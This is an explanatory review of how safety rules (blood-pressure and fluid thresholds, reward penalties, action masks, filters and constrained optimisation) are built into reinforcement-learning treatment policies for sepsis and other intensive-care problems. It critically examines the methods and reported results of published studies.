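Doctors can agree that dangerously low blood pressure needs treatment and still disagree about how low is dangerous. MacKay, Piper and Docherty (2026), in *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness*, interviewed 18 intensive-care consultants in Edinburgh. Twelve used a standard target of 65 mmHg and six used something else. Sixteen thought that patients with chronically high blood pressure might need a higher target, while one would accept 55 to 60 in someone young and fit. Definitions of low pressure during surgery vary even more. A review cited in *Association Between Fentanyl Use and Post-Intubation Mean Arterial Pressure During Rapid Sequence Intubation* (2024) found cut-offs from 50 to 75, and others based on how far a patient's pressure had fallen from its baseline.

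Outcome data don't supply a clear cut-off either. *Mean arterial pressure and mortality in patients with distributive shock* (2018) followed 5,347 patients in MIMIC-III, the database behind the AI Clinician. The death rate in intensive care rose by 5.1 percentage points for each additional two hours with a MAP below 65, by 7.9 points below 60 and by 14.4 points below 55. The increase was larger at lower pressures, but there was no obvious point at which a rule should start. These patients had been on vasopressors for at least six hours, and the sickest probably had both the lowest pressures and the highest death rate, so the figures can't show what would happen if low pressure were left untreated.

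In the same study, 17.2% of patients spent more than two hours in a row below 55 mm Hg, and 62.0% spent that long below 65 mm Hg. Raising the threshold from 55 to 65 mm Hg would therefore more than triple the number of patients a rule covers.

This is why Festor and colleagues compared the AI Clinician with doctors across a range of blood-pressure thresholds. If the program had looked safer than doctors at 55 and more dangerous at 60, the result would have depended mostly on the choice of threshold. The AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe choices than doctors in A, B and D, and the difference in C was not significant. The test treats decision points as independent even though many come from the same patient, so the p-values are probably too small. More importantly, a result that holds at every threshold gives no basis for choosing which one to enforce. A low threshold such as 55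 stays below the targets most doctors would defend, but it misses harm to patients who need higher blood pressure.

Fluid status, meaning whether a patient has too little or too much fluid in the circulation, is harder still because the records contain no direct measure of it. Festor and colleagues used CVP in scenarios C and D, but called it a poor proxy, though the closest in the data, with no clear cut-off in either direction. The fluid balance in D is also inexact. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* (2021) points out that electronic records miss the water patients lose through skin and breath, so a patient with a recorded surplus of ten litres may be carrying rather less.

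Grouping data into time windows also loses information about timing. Of 13 sepsis studies listed by Sun and Tang (2025) in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, ten used only four-hour windows, combining all the measurements in each window and all the doses. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined how such windows affect intensive-care records of insulin treatment. When a glucose reading and the insulin adjustment that followed it fell in the same window, the processing reversed their apparent order in over 70% of cases, making the reading seem to result from the adjustment. Averaging also hid many episodes of very high or very low glucose.

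Windows could create false breaches of scenario A in much the same way. Suppose a patient's MAP is 45 for three hours, then rises to 75 for the fourth because a doctor has given fluid. The window's average is 52.5. If researchers pair the measurements in each window with the treatment in the next, and the recovered patient needs none, the data will show a MAP below 55 and no treatment.

Very short intervals are instead vulnerable to false readings, which can occur when a probe detaches or a nurse flushes the line. MacKay and colleagues had readings every minute and counted low pressure only when it lasted five minutes in a row.

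### Why doctors broke two of the rules more often than not

If doctors usually take an action, as they did in scenarios A and C, it is hard to claim that experts agree it is plainly dangerous. Festor and colleagues offer several explanations. Doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients were dying and their doctors had stopped treating low pressure; the researchers tried to exclude these patients but believe some remained. Others had an unusual condition, such as a brain injury, for which doctors deliberately keep pressure high. The remaining breaches would be lapses, perhaps because staff were short of time.

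To look for patterns, they trained a model for each scenario to predict, from a patient's recorded features, when a doctor would take the "unsafe" action. They then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions.

Raised blood pressure targets can't explain breaches of A or C, because a doctor who wants high pressure has even more reason to treat low pressure. They could explain some breaches of B, where doctors gave the maximum vasopressor dose even though MAP was above 95, but those breaches were rare.

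End-of-life care also seems unlikely to be the main cause. Dying patients should tend to have failing organs and high lactate, but the breaches in A were associated with low lactate, less organ failure and no sedation. Dying patients could still account for a minority of the cases without this showing in the overall pattern.

That makes tolerance of mild illness look like the best explanation, but part of the evidence for it may be circular. The measure of organ failure was the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment), which gives more points for higher doses of vasopressors. A patient with low pressure scores one point for circulation if given no vasopressor, and four if given a high dose. If the score and the dose came from the same time window, leaving a patient untreated would itself have lowered the score. The same scoring rule could explain why breaches of B, which by definition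 involve the maximum dose, went with high scores. Lactate isn't part of SOFA, so its association with A is better evidence.

Even if the link with mild illness is real, several explanations would leave the same pattern in the records. The doctor may have examined the patient and judged the pressure harmless. One of the Edinburgh consultants asked, "If cerebrating and peeing but MAP is low, so what?" The team may also have been overstretched and treated its sickest patients first, while milder cases waited. And if a patient looks well with a MAP of 50, the reading may be wrong.

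Some evidence suggests that deliberate tolerance is not the whole answer. MacKay and colleagues found a pressure target in the notes of all 66 patients they studied, and no target at admission was below 60. If doctors in Boston set similar targets when the MIMIC-III data were collected, between 2001 and 2012, a MAP under 55 would have been too low for nearly every patient, though practice may well have been different then. The untreated patients in scenario C also tended to have a low fluid balance and pass little urine. These are signs that they needed fluid, which suggests that treatment was missed.

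Scenario D raises a different difficulty. Doctors were more likely to give the maximum dose of fluid when a patient was passing little urine. Festor and colleagues say this is a common decision, although it may do harm and fail to help the kidneys. If so, many of these doctors were acting on a belief that conflicts with the rule rather than being careless, and a broader panel might have disagreed about the action.

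The dose records don't show why a doctor held back, because a decision to do nothing looks the same as a failure to decide. The rule works as intended if most breaches of A were lapses, but if most were sound judgements, it forbids something that many experts would defend, and the scenario needs splitting, as a RAND/UCLA panel would do. Independent clinicians who don't know the rule could help settle this by reading the full notes for a few hundred breaches and saying which decisions they would defend.

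### Rules on actions, changes and results

Each of the four scenarios pairs one action with one state. A program can check a rule in this form before anyone gives the dose, and a panel rates scenarios in the same form.

Some harms come from the change between one action and the next. To check for the sudden change in vasopressor dose that Jia, Lawton and colleagues identified, a program has to store the previous dose.

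In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapted AMLAS to reinforcement learning. Hawkins and colleagues had designed it mainly for programs that learn from labelled examples. Imrie and colleagues argue that developers should look at whole sequences of actions and states, because they seldom know beforehand how these affect one another. In their example, a delivery vehicle may spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A sepsis team could similarly limit the time a patient spends with a MAP below 55, which would catch delays that a test at a single moment misses.

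Such a rule judges the patient's resulting state instead of the doctor's action. Other work on treatment policies does this too. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets one limit for sepsis, a blood lactate of 8.5 mmol per litre. For another group of patients on vasopressors, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses graded costs that grow as the patient gets further from safety:

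- High blood pressure costs (MAP − 85) / 10, up to a maximum of 2.
- High lactate costs (lactate − 2) / 2, up to a maximum of 2.
- Low urine output and low blood oxygen each cost up to 1.

A patient with a MAP of 95, a lactate of 4, half the minimum urine output and adequate oxygen would have a total cost of 1 + 1 + 0.75 = 2.75 at that step. Grading avoids treating a MAP of 94 as safe and 96 as a violation, but someone still has to choose where each cost starts and how fast it rises. The two works use very different thresholds for unsafe lactate, 2.0 and 8.5.

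With a rule about results, a team doesn't have to decide which dose is wrong, which helps when experts can't say. But experts can agree that a lactate of 9 is bad without agreeing that any particular action caused it. A dying patient's lactate may rise whatever the doctor does, so a policy that treats the sickest patients could look the most dangerous. To apply the rule before giving a dose, the program must also predict the dose's effect, which is hardest for doses that clinicians rarely gave.

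### Writing exceptions into a rule

An exception is one more condition in the test. Scenario A could allow for individual targets and end-of-life care if a team rewrote it like this:

Breach = MAP more than 10 below the patient's target for 15 minutes, AND no vasopressor, AND fluid ≤ 20 ml/hour, AND no decision to limit treatment

The margin and duration are only illustrations, and a panel would have to decide them. The threshold stays at 55 for a patient with the usual target of 65 and rises to 70 for a patient with a brain injury and a target of 80. Scenario B could apply when MAP is more than 30 above target, which means above 95 for most patients and above 110 for the patient with the brain injury.

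Some hospitals have the data for this, though not always in a form a program can use. MacKay and colleagues had to collect each target from the medical notes and confirm it with the nurses. Targets ranged from 60 to 100, and doctors changed them for 10 of the 66 patients within three days, so a program would need the current target and the time of each change. It would also need the time of any decision to limit treatment, since a decision made in the evening doesn't excuse an omission that morning. The program has to use the diagnoses doctors knew at the time. Hospitals often assign diagnosis codes after discharge, so a rule that relied on those codes would work on old records but fail while patients were being treated.

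Some plausible exceptions are unjustified. Patients with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver, usually have lower blood pressure than other people, and some of the Edinburgh consultants set lower targets for them. *Sepsis in end-stage liver disease and acute-on-chronic liver failure* (2026) describes a trial in such patients that compared a MAP target of 80 to 85 with one of 60 to 65. The higher target improved kidney recovery but caused more adverse events and did not improve survival. The trial may justify a modest target for these patients, but even its lower target was above 55, so it gives no reason to exempt them from scenario A.

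An exception for patients with normal lactate would be riskier. It would match what doctors did, but it could excuse many of the breaches in A, whether they were judgements or lapses. A panel should rate that situation as a separate scenario before anyone adds the exception to the rule.

Old records will often lack the target or the reason for a decision. A check can then return "cannot tell" instead of counting a violation, and researchers can report the number of such cases beside the violation rate.

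## Penalising agreed harms during training

Once a program can check a rule on recorded data, the simplest way to use the rule in training is to deduct points whenever an action breaks it. The learning method can stay the same because it is already designed to find the actions that earn the most points. In the University of York account, Festor and Komorowski suggest that this would work for any policy learned from rewards, provided researchers can define the behaviour they want to prevent.

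### When a penalty changes the choice

If r(s, a) is the original reward and p is the size of the penalty, the new reward is

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − p · 1[rule broken]

The last factor equals 1 if action *a* breaks a safety rule in state *s*, and 0 otherwise. Later treatment may break rules too, so the value of an action falls by p for every violation to expect from that step on:

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − p · N(s, a)

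N(s, a) is the expected number of violations after taking *a* in *s* and then following the policy, with later ones discounted by γ. Let *h* be a harmful action and *b* the best action that obeys the rules. With the same policy afterwards, the program gives up *h* for *b* only if

Q(s, h) − Q(s, b) < p · [N(s, h) − N(s, b)]

If *h* breaks a rule once and neither action leads to further violations, the bracket equals 1. The program then drops the harmful action only if that action's lead is smaller than *p*.

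Suppose that, on the AI Clinician's scale of −100 to +100, the penalty is 30 and the best permitted dose has a value of 40. The penalty lowers a harmful dose with a value of 62 to 32, which is below 40, so the program no longer recommends it. A harmful dose with a value of 75 still scores 45 after the penalty and remains the recommended dose.

Later violations can weaken the penalty. If the permitted dose leaves the patient in a condition where the policy has a 50% chance of breaking a rule at the next step, the bracket shrinks to about 0.5 and the penalty to 15 points, which is too small to cancel even the 22-point lead.

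Large leads are most likely to be wrong where doctors rarely took the action. In the invented example where eight of ten untreated patients lived, doing nothing led by 40 points, so a 30-point penalty on doing nothing would not change the recommendation. If one more of the ten had died, the lead would have been 20 points and the same penalty would have reversed the recommendation.

### Retraining the AI Clinician

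Festor and colleagues applied this method to the four unsafe scenarios. They deducted 30 points for each recorded decision that matched one of these scenarios and retrained the AI Clinician with Q-learning. They arrived at 30 by trial and error, and call it "necessary and sufficient to alter the AI policy".

| Who chose the dose | Unsafe choices | Share of all 984,269 decision points | Share of the roughly 158,000 points where a rule could apply |
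|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.2% | 13.6% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.0% | 12.7% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.9% | 12.0% |

Festor and colleagues emphasise that the retrained policy made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the clinicians, but more than half of that difference existed before they added any penalty. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original policy's violations, or 5.7%. Even some of this small reduction may come from a change of algorithm, because Komorowski and colleagues found the original policy by policy iteration, whereas the retraining used Q-learning. The counts also come from the training records, so they don't show how the policy would behave with new patients.

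So many violations may have remained because some harmful actions scored more than 30 points above any alternative. Leaving low blood pressure untreated could have had such a lead if the patients whom doctors left untreated were fairly well and usually survived.

Another likely reason is that the program could learn about the penalty only from violations in the records. According to the York account, the penalty applied whenever the program suggested an unsafe dose, but in the article, Festor and colleagues deduct the points where a doctor gave one. Q-learning corrects the value of an action only when that action appears in the data. If doctors never gave the maximum vasopressor dose to patients with high blood pressure in a certain state, that dose would never incur a penalty there, however dangerous it was.

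The AI Clinician's coarse states could also dilute the penalty. If the retrained version kept the original 750 or so states, each covers about 1,300 decision points on average. Suppose that in one state doctors gave neither treatment at 400 decision points, and MAP was below 55 at 60 of them. Only those 60 decisions incur the 30-point penalty, so the value of doing nothing falls by an average of 60/400 × 30 = 4.5 points. If doing nothing was valued ten points above the next-best option, the program would still recommend it for everyone in the state, including patients with dangerously low blood pressure.

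A bigger penalty would not solve this problem cleanly. The team would have to set the penalty at 200 to deduct an average of 30 points in that state. The program might then treat every patient in that state, including the large majority for whom doing nothing broke no rule, because it can't give the two groups different doses unless the state separates them.

The article doesn't test any of these explanations. Breaking down the 18,929 remaining violations by state would help distinguish between the explanations by showing how often the program's recommendation was unsafe for only a minority of the patients who shared a state.

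### Penalising sudden changes of dose

Jia and colleagues addressed the harm of jumping between no vasopressor and the highest level in consecutive doses. They adapted a published program that estimates action values with a neural network, which can use a patient's measurements directly, without a table of 750 states. The program's final reward was +15 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −15 if not.

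The program's five vasopressor levels had median doses of 0, 0.04, 0.135, 0.27 and 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors usually regard doses above 0.5 as high and rarely go above 1.0. Jia and colleagues therefore considered it clearly dangerous to change the dose from 0 to 0.786, or the reverse, in one step.

They made two alterations. One was an extra feature in the state that records how much the vasopressor dose has changed since the previous step. The other was a penalty in the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce:

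L(θ) = E[(Q_target − Q(s, a; θ))²] + λ₁ max(|Q(s, a; θ)| − 20, 0) + λ₂ max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

θ denotes the network's weights. The squared term measures how far the current estimate is from the Q-learning target. The λ₁ term, which the earlier program also had, discourages values beyond ±20. The λ₂ term is the safety penalty, which applies only to dose changes larger than 0.75. V_change is the dose the program recommends minus the dose at the previous step.

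| Policy | Test patients with a maximal jump (of 2,160) | Share of time on vasopressors |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 57 (2.6%) | 15% |
| Learned policy before the alterations | 756 (35%) | 38% |
| Learned policy after the alterations | 170 (7.87%) | 24% |

The number of patients with a maximal jump fell by 77.5%, far more than in the AI Clinician, but it was still three times the number under clinicians. In a 2021 follow-up, Jia and colleagues required sudden changes to be "close to clinician practice" and concluded that the altered policy met this requirement, though they had not set a figure for "close".

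It isn't clear which alteration produced the improvement, because neither paper tests them separately. The altered policy also recommended vasopressors much less often, which left fewer occasions for a jump. To separate the effects, a team would have to train four versions (with neither alteration, each alone, and both) several times each, since neural networks trained on the same data can differ by chance.

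The way the network is trained gives reason to doubt that the penalty contributed at all. Gradient descent calculates how a tiny change in each weight would alter the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. But V_change depends on the weights only through an argmax, which picks the dose with the highest estimated value. A tiny change in the weights almost never changes which dose that is, so V_change almost never affects how the weights are adjusted.

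Suppose a patient has been on no vasopressor, and the network estimates a value of 8.3 for the highest dose and 8.0 for a low one. The program recommends 0.786, which exceeds the limit by 0.036, so the penalty is 0.036 × λ₂. Lowering the estimate from 8.3 to 8.29 changes neither the recommendation nor the penalty, so the penalty's gradient is zero. At the point where the two estimates are equal, the penalty jumps to zero and has no gradient. As printed, the term therefore increases the loss but provides no gradient that training could use to adjust the weights.

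Programmers can work around this problem by replacing the single chosen dose with an average of all five, weighted by a smooth function of their estimated values. Lowering the estimated value of a dangerous dose then gradually lowers the penalty. They can also put the penalty in the reward, as Festor and colleagues did. Neither paper by Jia and colleagues mentions a workaround. Unless their software used one, the improvement must have come from the extra feature, from the lower vasopressor use that accompanied it, or from chance differences between training runs.

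Even a penalty with a usable gradient might have missed some jumps. Training uses stored records, so the "previous dose" in the formula is presumably the one the doctors gave. But when Jia and colleagues counted jumps, they compared the program's recommendations at consecutive steps. If doctors held a patient at 0.27 for two steps while the program recommended 0.786 and then 0, neither recommendation would be more than 0.75 from the doctors' dose, so the penalty would be zero both times. The patient would still be counted as having a maximal jump.

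Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, put a similar penalty in the reward. The devices are small pumps that support a failing heart, and doctors wean a patient by turning the pump down in steps. The program chooses one of eight support levels each hour. It loses points in proportion to any change of more than two levels, while smaller changes cost nothing:

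Action-change penalty = Σ |aₜ − aₜ₋₁|, counting only changes greater than 2

Tumay and colleagues trained the program on records of 379 patients and tested it in a simulator learned from the same dataset. Over six simulated hours, its average action-change penalty was 0.018, compared with 0.459 for the same learning method without their additions and 1.79 for the doctors' own decisions. Its weaning score was slightly higher than that of the method without the additions (0.173 against 0.147), so it didn't achieve the lower penalty by refusing to wean. However, the additions also included a penalty for unsupported actions, so the comparison again doesn't isolate the effect of penalising change.

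These changes may also not be an agreed harm. The manufacturer suggests lowering support two levels at a time, which gives the limit some basis. But Tumay and colleagues describe their clinical measures as their own proxies, which intensive-care doctors have yet to review. The doctors' score was about 100 times the program's, so a panel would need to ask whether the doctors' larger changes were mistakes or responses to something missing from the pump's data.

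### Rewarding safe ranges

A team can also reward the program for keeping a patient's measurements within agreed limits. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for mechanical ventilation, where a machine breathes for the patient and badly chosen settings can injure the lungs. They used records of 12,572 patients from three databases, covering about 1.25 million hours. The program chose six ventilator settings every hour. Experienced physicians helped them choose seven measurements, with a safe range and a weight for each.

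| Measurement | Safe range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pH | 7.3–7.45 | 2 |
| Oxygen pressure in arterial blood | 55–80 mm Hg | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation from a blood sample | 88–96% | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation from a skin sensor | 88–96% | 2 |
| Carbon dioxide pressure in arterial blood | 28–55 mm Hg | 2 |
| Mean arterial pressure | 60–109 mm Hg | 1 |
| Heart rate | 70–109 per minute | 1 |

The safe-range reward is the total weight of the measurements within their ranges, divided by the total weight of all seven:

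r_range = Σ wᵢ · 1[measurement i in range] / Σ wᵢ

The weights add up to 12. A patient with a pH of 7.25 and a MAP of 58, but everything else in range, scores 9/12 = 0.75 for that hour.

Alone, this reward would favour keeping patients on the ventilator, since every extra hour could earn up to one more point. Yousuf and colleagues therefore deduct one point per hour. The patient in the example now scores −0.25, and a patient with every measurement in range scores zero. The deduction turns the safe-range reward into a penalty for the weighted share of measurements out of range.

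They also wanted to reward getting patients off the ventilator alive. They measured this by ventilator-free days, the days a patient spends alive and off the machine within about a month of starting ventilation. If a patient comes off early but soon dies or needs the machine again, only the days in between count. They added a share of this score at every hour of the stay instead of awarding it all at the end.

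Their reason was that a large final reward can outweigh small hourly ones. To test this, they measured the correlation between the program's estimated values and how well patients had stayed within the safe ranges. It was 0.37 when the final reward was based on ventilator-free days, but 0.04 when the final reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. That was about the same as when they left the safe ranges out altogether (−0.04). With a reward that large, the ranges physicians had helped to define had almost no influence on the program's estimated values.

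The correlation measures the program's valuations rather than its actions, so a policy with a higher figure might not keep more patients within range. The weights also matter, because the formula penalises a MAP of 35 exactly as much as a heart rate of 69, and a saturation of 98%, measured both ways, four times as much as either. Few doctors would rank the three this way, even though too much oxygen can do harm. Physicians can agree on every range in the table without agreeing on the penalties the formula assigns.

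### How many lives a violation is worth

Any penalty added to a survival reward determines how large a gain in survival is enough for the program to break a rule. On the AI Clinician's scale, survival and death are 200 points apart, so a penalty of 30 equals 15 percentage points of survival. The program will break a rule if it estimates that doing so raises the patient's chance of living by more than that.

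The rate also depends on technical choices that have nothing to do with medicine:

- **Discounting.** With γ = 0.99 and four-hour steps, the survival reward shrinks the further away it is. For a patient whose stay ends in three days, 30 points equal 18 percentage points of survival. For one whose stay ends in a week, they equal 23.
- **Length of a step.** Eight hours of untreated low blood pressure make two violations in four-hour steps and cost 60 points. In one-hour steps they make eight and cost 240, which is more than the difference between life and death.
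- **Size of the final reward.** In Jia and colleagues' program, survival and death are only 30 points apart, so a 30-point penalty would cancel the whole value of surviving.

Clinicians on the York project judged certain actions dangerous, but no expert agreed to any of these rates. The clinicians did not say how much extra survival would justify a dangerous action, or whether untreated low blood pressure and excess fluid deserve the same penalty. Festor and colleagues gave all four scenarios the same penalty. They chose 30 because it changed the policy, and they suggest tuning the penalties to reach a satisfactory balance between safety and performance.

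Tumay and colleagues also tuned their penalty, keeping the versions that did best in their simulator because, they write, "there is no golden aggregation of the medical metrics". The resulting weight on sudden changes was 1.0 for the real patients, 0.5 for one artificial dataset and 0 for another with more noise. With a weight of 0, the program received no penalty for changing the pump level abruptly.

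A panel may be unable to supply the missing rate. Many members would probably reject the question of how much a patient's chance of survival would have to rise before they accepted leaving a MAP below 55 untreated. They call the action harmful because they believe it makes patients more likely to die, so if the records seem to show a large survival benefit, they will doubt the records.

On this view, a penalty corrects for estimates that are probably wrong, and its size should depend on how wrong they could be. Suppose the ten untreated patients in the example had a true survival chance of 60%, the same as treated patients. There would still be about a 17% chance that eight or more of them survived, which would put doing nothing at least 40 points ahead. A correction for errors like this should be larger where there are fewer records, but the 30-point penalty was the same everywhere.

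Modest penalties have the advantage that strong evidence can override them. Scenario B, for example, can also include patients with a brain injury whose doctors deliberately keep their blood pressure high. If the records showed that these patients benefited greatly, a policy with a modest penalty could still recommend the treatment. The policy would need a state that distinguishes these patients from others with high blood pressure, and enough records of them. Without both, the program cannot distinguish a justified exception from survival by chance.

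### What replaces the penalised action

Penalising an action lowers its value, so the program chooses whichever alternative now has the highest value, which experts may not have assessed. After retraining, the AI Clinician recommended more low-dose vasopressor. Festor and colleagues suggest that, under scenarios A and C, it was correcting cases of untreated low blood pressure.

This makes sense for scenario A because even the smallest dose of vasopressor satisfies the rule. In Jia and colleagues' program, the lowest level began at 0.002 micrograms per kilogram per minute, less than a hundredth of the 0.27 at the middle of the second-highest level. A patient with a MAP of 45 might get almost no benefit from so little, but the violation would no longer be counted. If the program gives one dose to everyone in a coarse state, a small dose is also the least disruptive way to avoid the penalty,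 since it has little effect on the patients who needed no treatment.

Only fluid, not low-dose vasopressor, can satisfy scenario C. Whether to rely on vasopressors or fluid is disputed, so a penalty for leaving patients untreated can push a policy towards one side even though no expert or trial result favoured that side.

Thresholds can leave similar gaps. Jia and colleagues penalised vasopressor changes above 0.75. A jump from no vasopressor to the highest dose is a change of 0.786, but a jump from the lowest dose to the highest is 0.746 and is not penalised. A policy could avoid every violation by giving the lowest dose before the highest, which would be nearly as abrupt for the patient. Jia and colleagues' patient-by-patient chart shows smoother doses overall, so this may not have happened often. But their follow-up puts all changes from 0 to 0.75 in a single category, so readers cannot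 tell a jump of 0.746 from no change.

Penalties can also conflict. If a patient's blood pressure collapses, a penalty for leaving it untreated pushes the program to respond quickly, while a penalty on large changes pushes it to respond slowly. Jia and colleagues penalise increases and decreases equally, as do Tumay and colleagues. Some of the 57 patients whose doctors made a maximal jump may have had emergencies of this kind. If a program is trained with both penalties, their relative sizes determine how quickly it treats the patient.

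Festor and colleagues noticed the shift to low-dose vasopressor because they compared how often the program recommended each of the 25 dose combinations before and after retraining. The violation count alone would not have revealed it. A team could take the combinations that became more common, find the states in which the program now recommends them, and give these cases to a panel as new scenarios to rate.

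## Blocking actions and limiting expected harm

A penalty lowers a harmful action's score but leaves the action available. When experts say that nobody should leave a blood pressure of 45 untreated, they probably mean that a program should never recommend it, whatever its score. A team can ensure this by blocking the action. A block removes a harmful dose whether it scores 35 or 300 points above the permitted ones, so nobody has to decide how to weigh a violation against survival. It also covers doses that doctors never gave, which a penalty on recorded violations can't cover.

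### Masks, filters and shields

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three ways to block an action. Masking removes forbidden actions before the policy chooses. Replacement lets the policy choose freely, then swaps a forbidden choice for either a random permitted action or a fixed fallback. Projection instead swaps it for the closest permitted action. Replacement and projection both filter the policy's choices before they reach the patient.

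Suppose a policy proposes no treatment for a patient with a MAP of 45, which scenario A forbids. A mask would rule out that choice, leaving the policy to select the remaining dose with the highest estimated value. A replacement filter could supply a standard starting dose that clinicians had agreed in advance. Projection would supply the smallest dose that passes the test, perhaps just over 20 ml of fluid an hour, which would satisfy the rule but do almost nothing for the patient. When a proposed dose is too high, projection lowers it to the permitted maximum. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (2024) argues that a simple cut-off does not account for how much each patient can tolerate.

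Krasowski and colleagues tried all three methods on two standard control problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a small drone. Every method kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms.

The guarantee depends on a model of the system. An action is allowed only if every state it could lead to is safe and has at least one safe action available, and so on to the end of the task. A shield is a monitor that checks actions while the program runs and intervenes before an unsafe one. Engineers can build a shield for a drone because they know its physics well enough to bound what could happen next.

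Nobody has a comparable model of a patient with sepsis. A shield that allowed only doses certain to keep MAP above 55 would probably allow none. Blocking doses in sepsis therefore guarantees only that the program won't recommend a dose that breaks a rule, and the patient's blood pressure may still collapse.

Blocking an omission also forces the program to act. If a probe slips and the monitor shows a mean arterial pressure of 45 mmHg in a patient whose true pressure is 80, the filter will require treatment. Unless the program can detect the false reading, the doctor has to catch the error.

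### Why the mask belongs inside the update

The easiest approach is to train a policy as usual and apply the mask only when it makes a recommendation. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows that the resulting policy can be poor even if it never breaks a rule. If the Bellman maximum in the Q-learning update includes forbidden actions, a state's learned value can reflect actions the policy will never be allowed to take.

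In their example, the program first chooses between two routes. The upper route leads to a second choice, between an unsafe path worth 3 and a safe path worth 1. The lower route is safe and worth 2. Ordinary Q-learning values the upper route at 3, so the program takes it. The mask then blocks the unsafe path, and the program ends up with 1.

The remedy is to restrict the maximum during training as well:

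Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ], where a′ ranges only over actions permitted in s′

The upper route is now worth 1, so the program takes the lower one and gets 2.

Similarly, a program might recommend a lot of fluid on the first day because its estimates assume that it can give the largest dose again on the second. If scenario D then blocks that dose because the patient is overloaded, the program has to continue from a position it would not have chosen if it had been trained with the block.

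A mask can use each patient's measurements instead of the program's coarse states. For each recorded step, a team can take the maximum over only the doses the mask permits for the patient's next set of measurements. In the earlier invented state, doctors left 400 patients untreated, 60 of whom had a MAP below 55. The mask would block doing nothing for those 60 and allow it for the other 340, whereas an averaged penalty would apply equally to all 400.

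The benefit of the restricted maximum varies. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic signals. Their program ranks its goals and discards actions that do badly on the more important ones. When the ranking left two goals unordered, discarding actions in training too, rather than only at the moment of decision, raised the car's success rate in the heaviest traffic from 50.3% to 64.2%. With a complete ranking, the rate rose only from 61.2% to 63.7%. They trained each version just three times and some results varied widely, so the smaller difference could be due to chance.

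### A filter that changed one decision in five

Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, combined safety training with a filter. They took four rules from the 2021 Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines and tested their method in ICU-Sepsis, a simulation based on MIMIC-III. They first trained a policy with CPQ-IQL, which penalised violations and adjusted the size of the penalty during training. The policy's violation rate over five training runs was 22.88%, the lowest of the methods they compared. They then added a filter that checked each action before the simulated patient received it, and the rate fell to 0.41%. Zhang and Mi call this a 97.2% reduction, but calculated from the two rates it is 98.2%.

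The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions. If the violation rate is also a share of decisions, the figures nearly match, so the policy broke a rule more than one time in five and the filter replaced almost every action that did. The 0.41% therefore reflects the filter far more than the policy, and a program that picked doses at random might score almost as well behind the same filter.

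The filter is still useful, but it also determines about a fifth of the treatment. Unless training accounted for those substitutions, the policy's values are calculated as if it could keep breaking rules, as in the example with the two routes. Zhang and Mi report that 78.4% of simulated patients survived under CPQ-IQL, but this figure is for the policy before filtering. Quoting it beside the 0.41% would wrongly imply that one system achieved both.

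The 22.88% is hard to interpret without knowing how often clinicians break the same four rules. If they break them about as often, the rules may cover choices that experts dispute, since not all experts agree that departing from a guideline's weaker suggestions is harmful. If clinicians rarely break them, the policy has learned to treat patients in ways that few doctors would accept, and its remaining decisions deserve a closer look too.

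One way to train a policy to choose actions its filter allows is to penalise it each time the filter intervenes. Krasowski and colleagues found that this improved performance in their experiments. If the filter then intervened less often as training went on, that would suggest the policy itself was learning the rules.

### Limiting the average

Some harms, such as a fall in a patient's oxygen level, have no single action behind them that a team could block. Researchers often handle such harms by limiting how much of them a policy causes on average. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost *c* to each step, which measures harm as the reward measures benefit, and a limit κ on the expected total:

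Maximise E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ cₜ ] ≤ κ

If the cost is 1 whenever the policy breaks a safety rule and 0 otherwise, and there is no discounting, κ is the largest acceptable average number of violations per patient.

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to solve such a problem, which combines the two goals in one expression called the Lagrangian:

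L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ [ V_c(π) − κ ]

V_r and V_c are the policy's expected total reward and cost. Experts choose only the limit on V_c, and the algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ, which acts as a penalty per unit of cost. It raises λ while V_c exceeds the limit and lowers λ while V_c is below it.

Suppose a team can use either of two policies. Policy A has an expected return of 80 and 0.10 violations per patient. Policy B has a return of 70 and 0.01 violations. The limit is 0.05, so A alone is not allowed. B is allowed, but the team can do better by assigning some patients to A at random. If *p* is the share treated under A, then

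0.10p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 0.04 / 0.09 ≈ 44%

The mixture returns 70 + 0.444 × 10 ≈ 74.4. The multiplier λ is the penalty per violation at which the two policies score equally. A returns 10 more points than B but has 0.09 more violations, so λ = 10 / 0.09 ≈ 111 points per violation. With a fixed penalty of 100, A would score higher, 70 to 69, and with a penalty of 120, B would score higher, 68.8 to 68. No fixed penalty produces the mixture by itself, which is one reason λ can swing back and forth during training.

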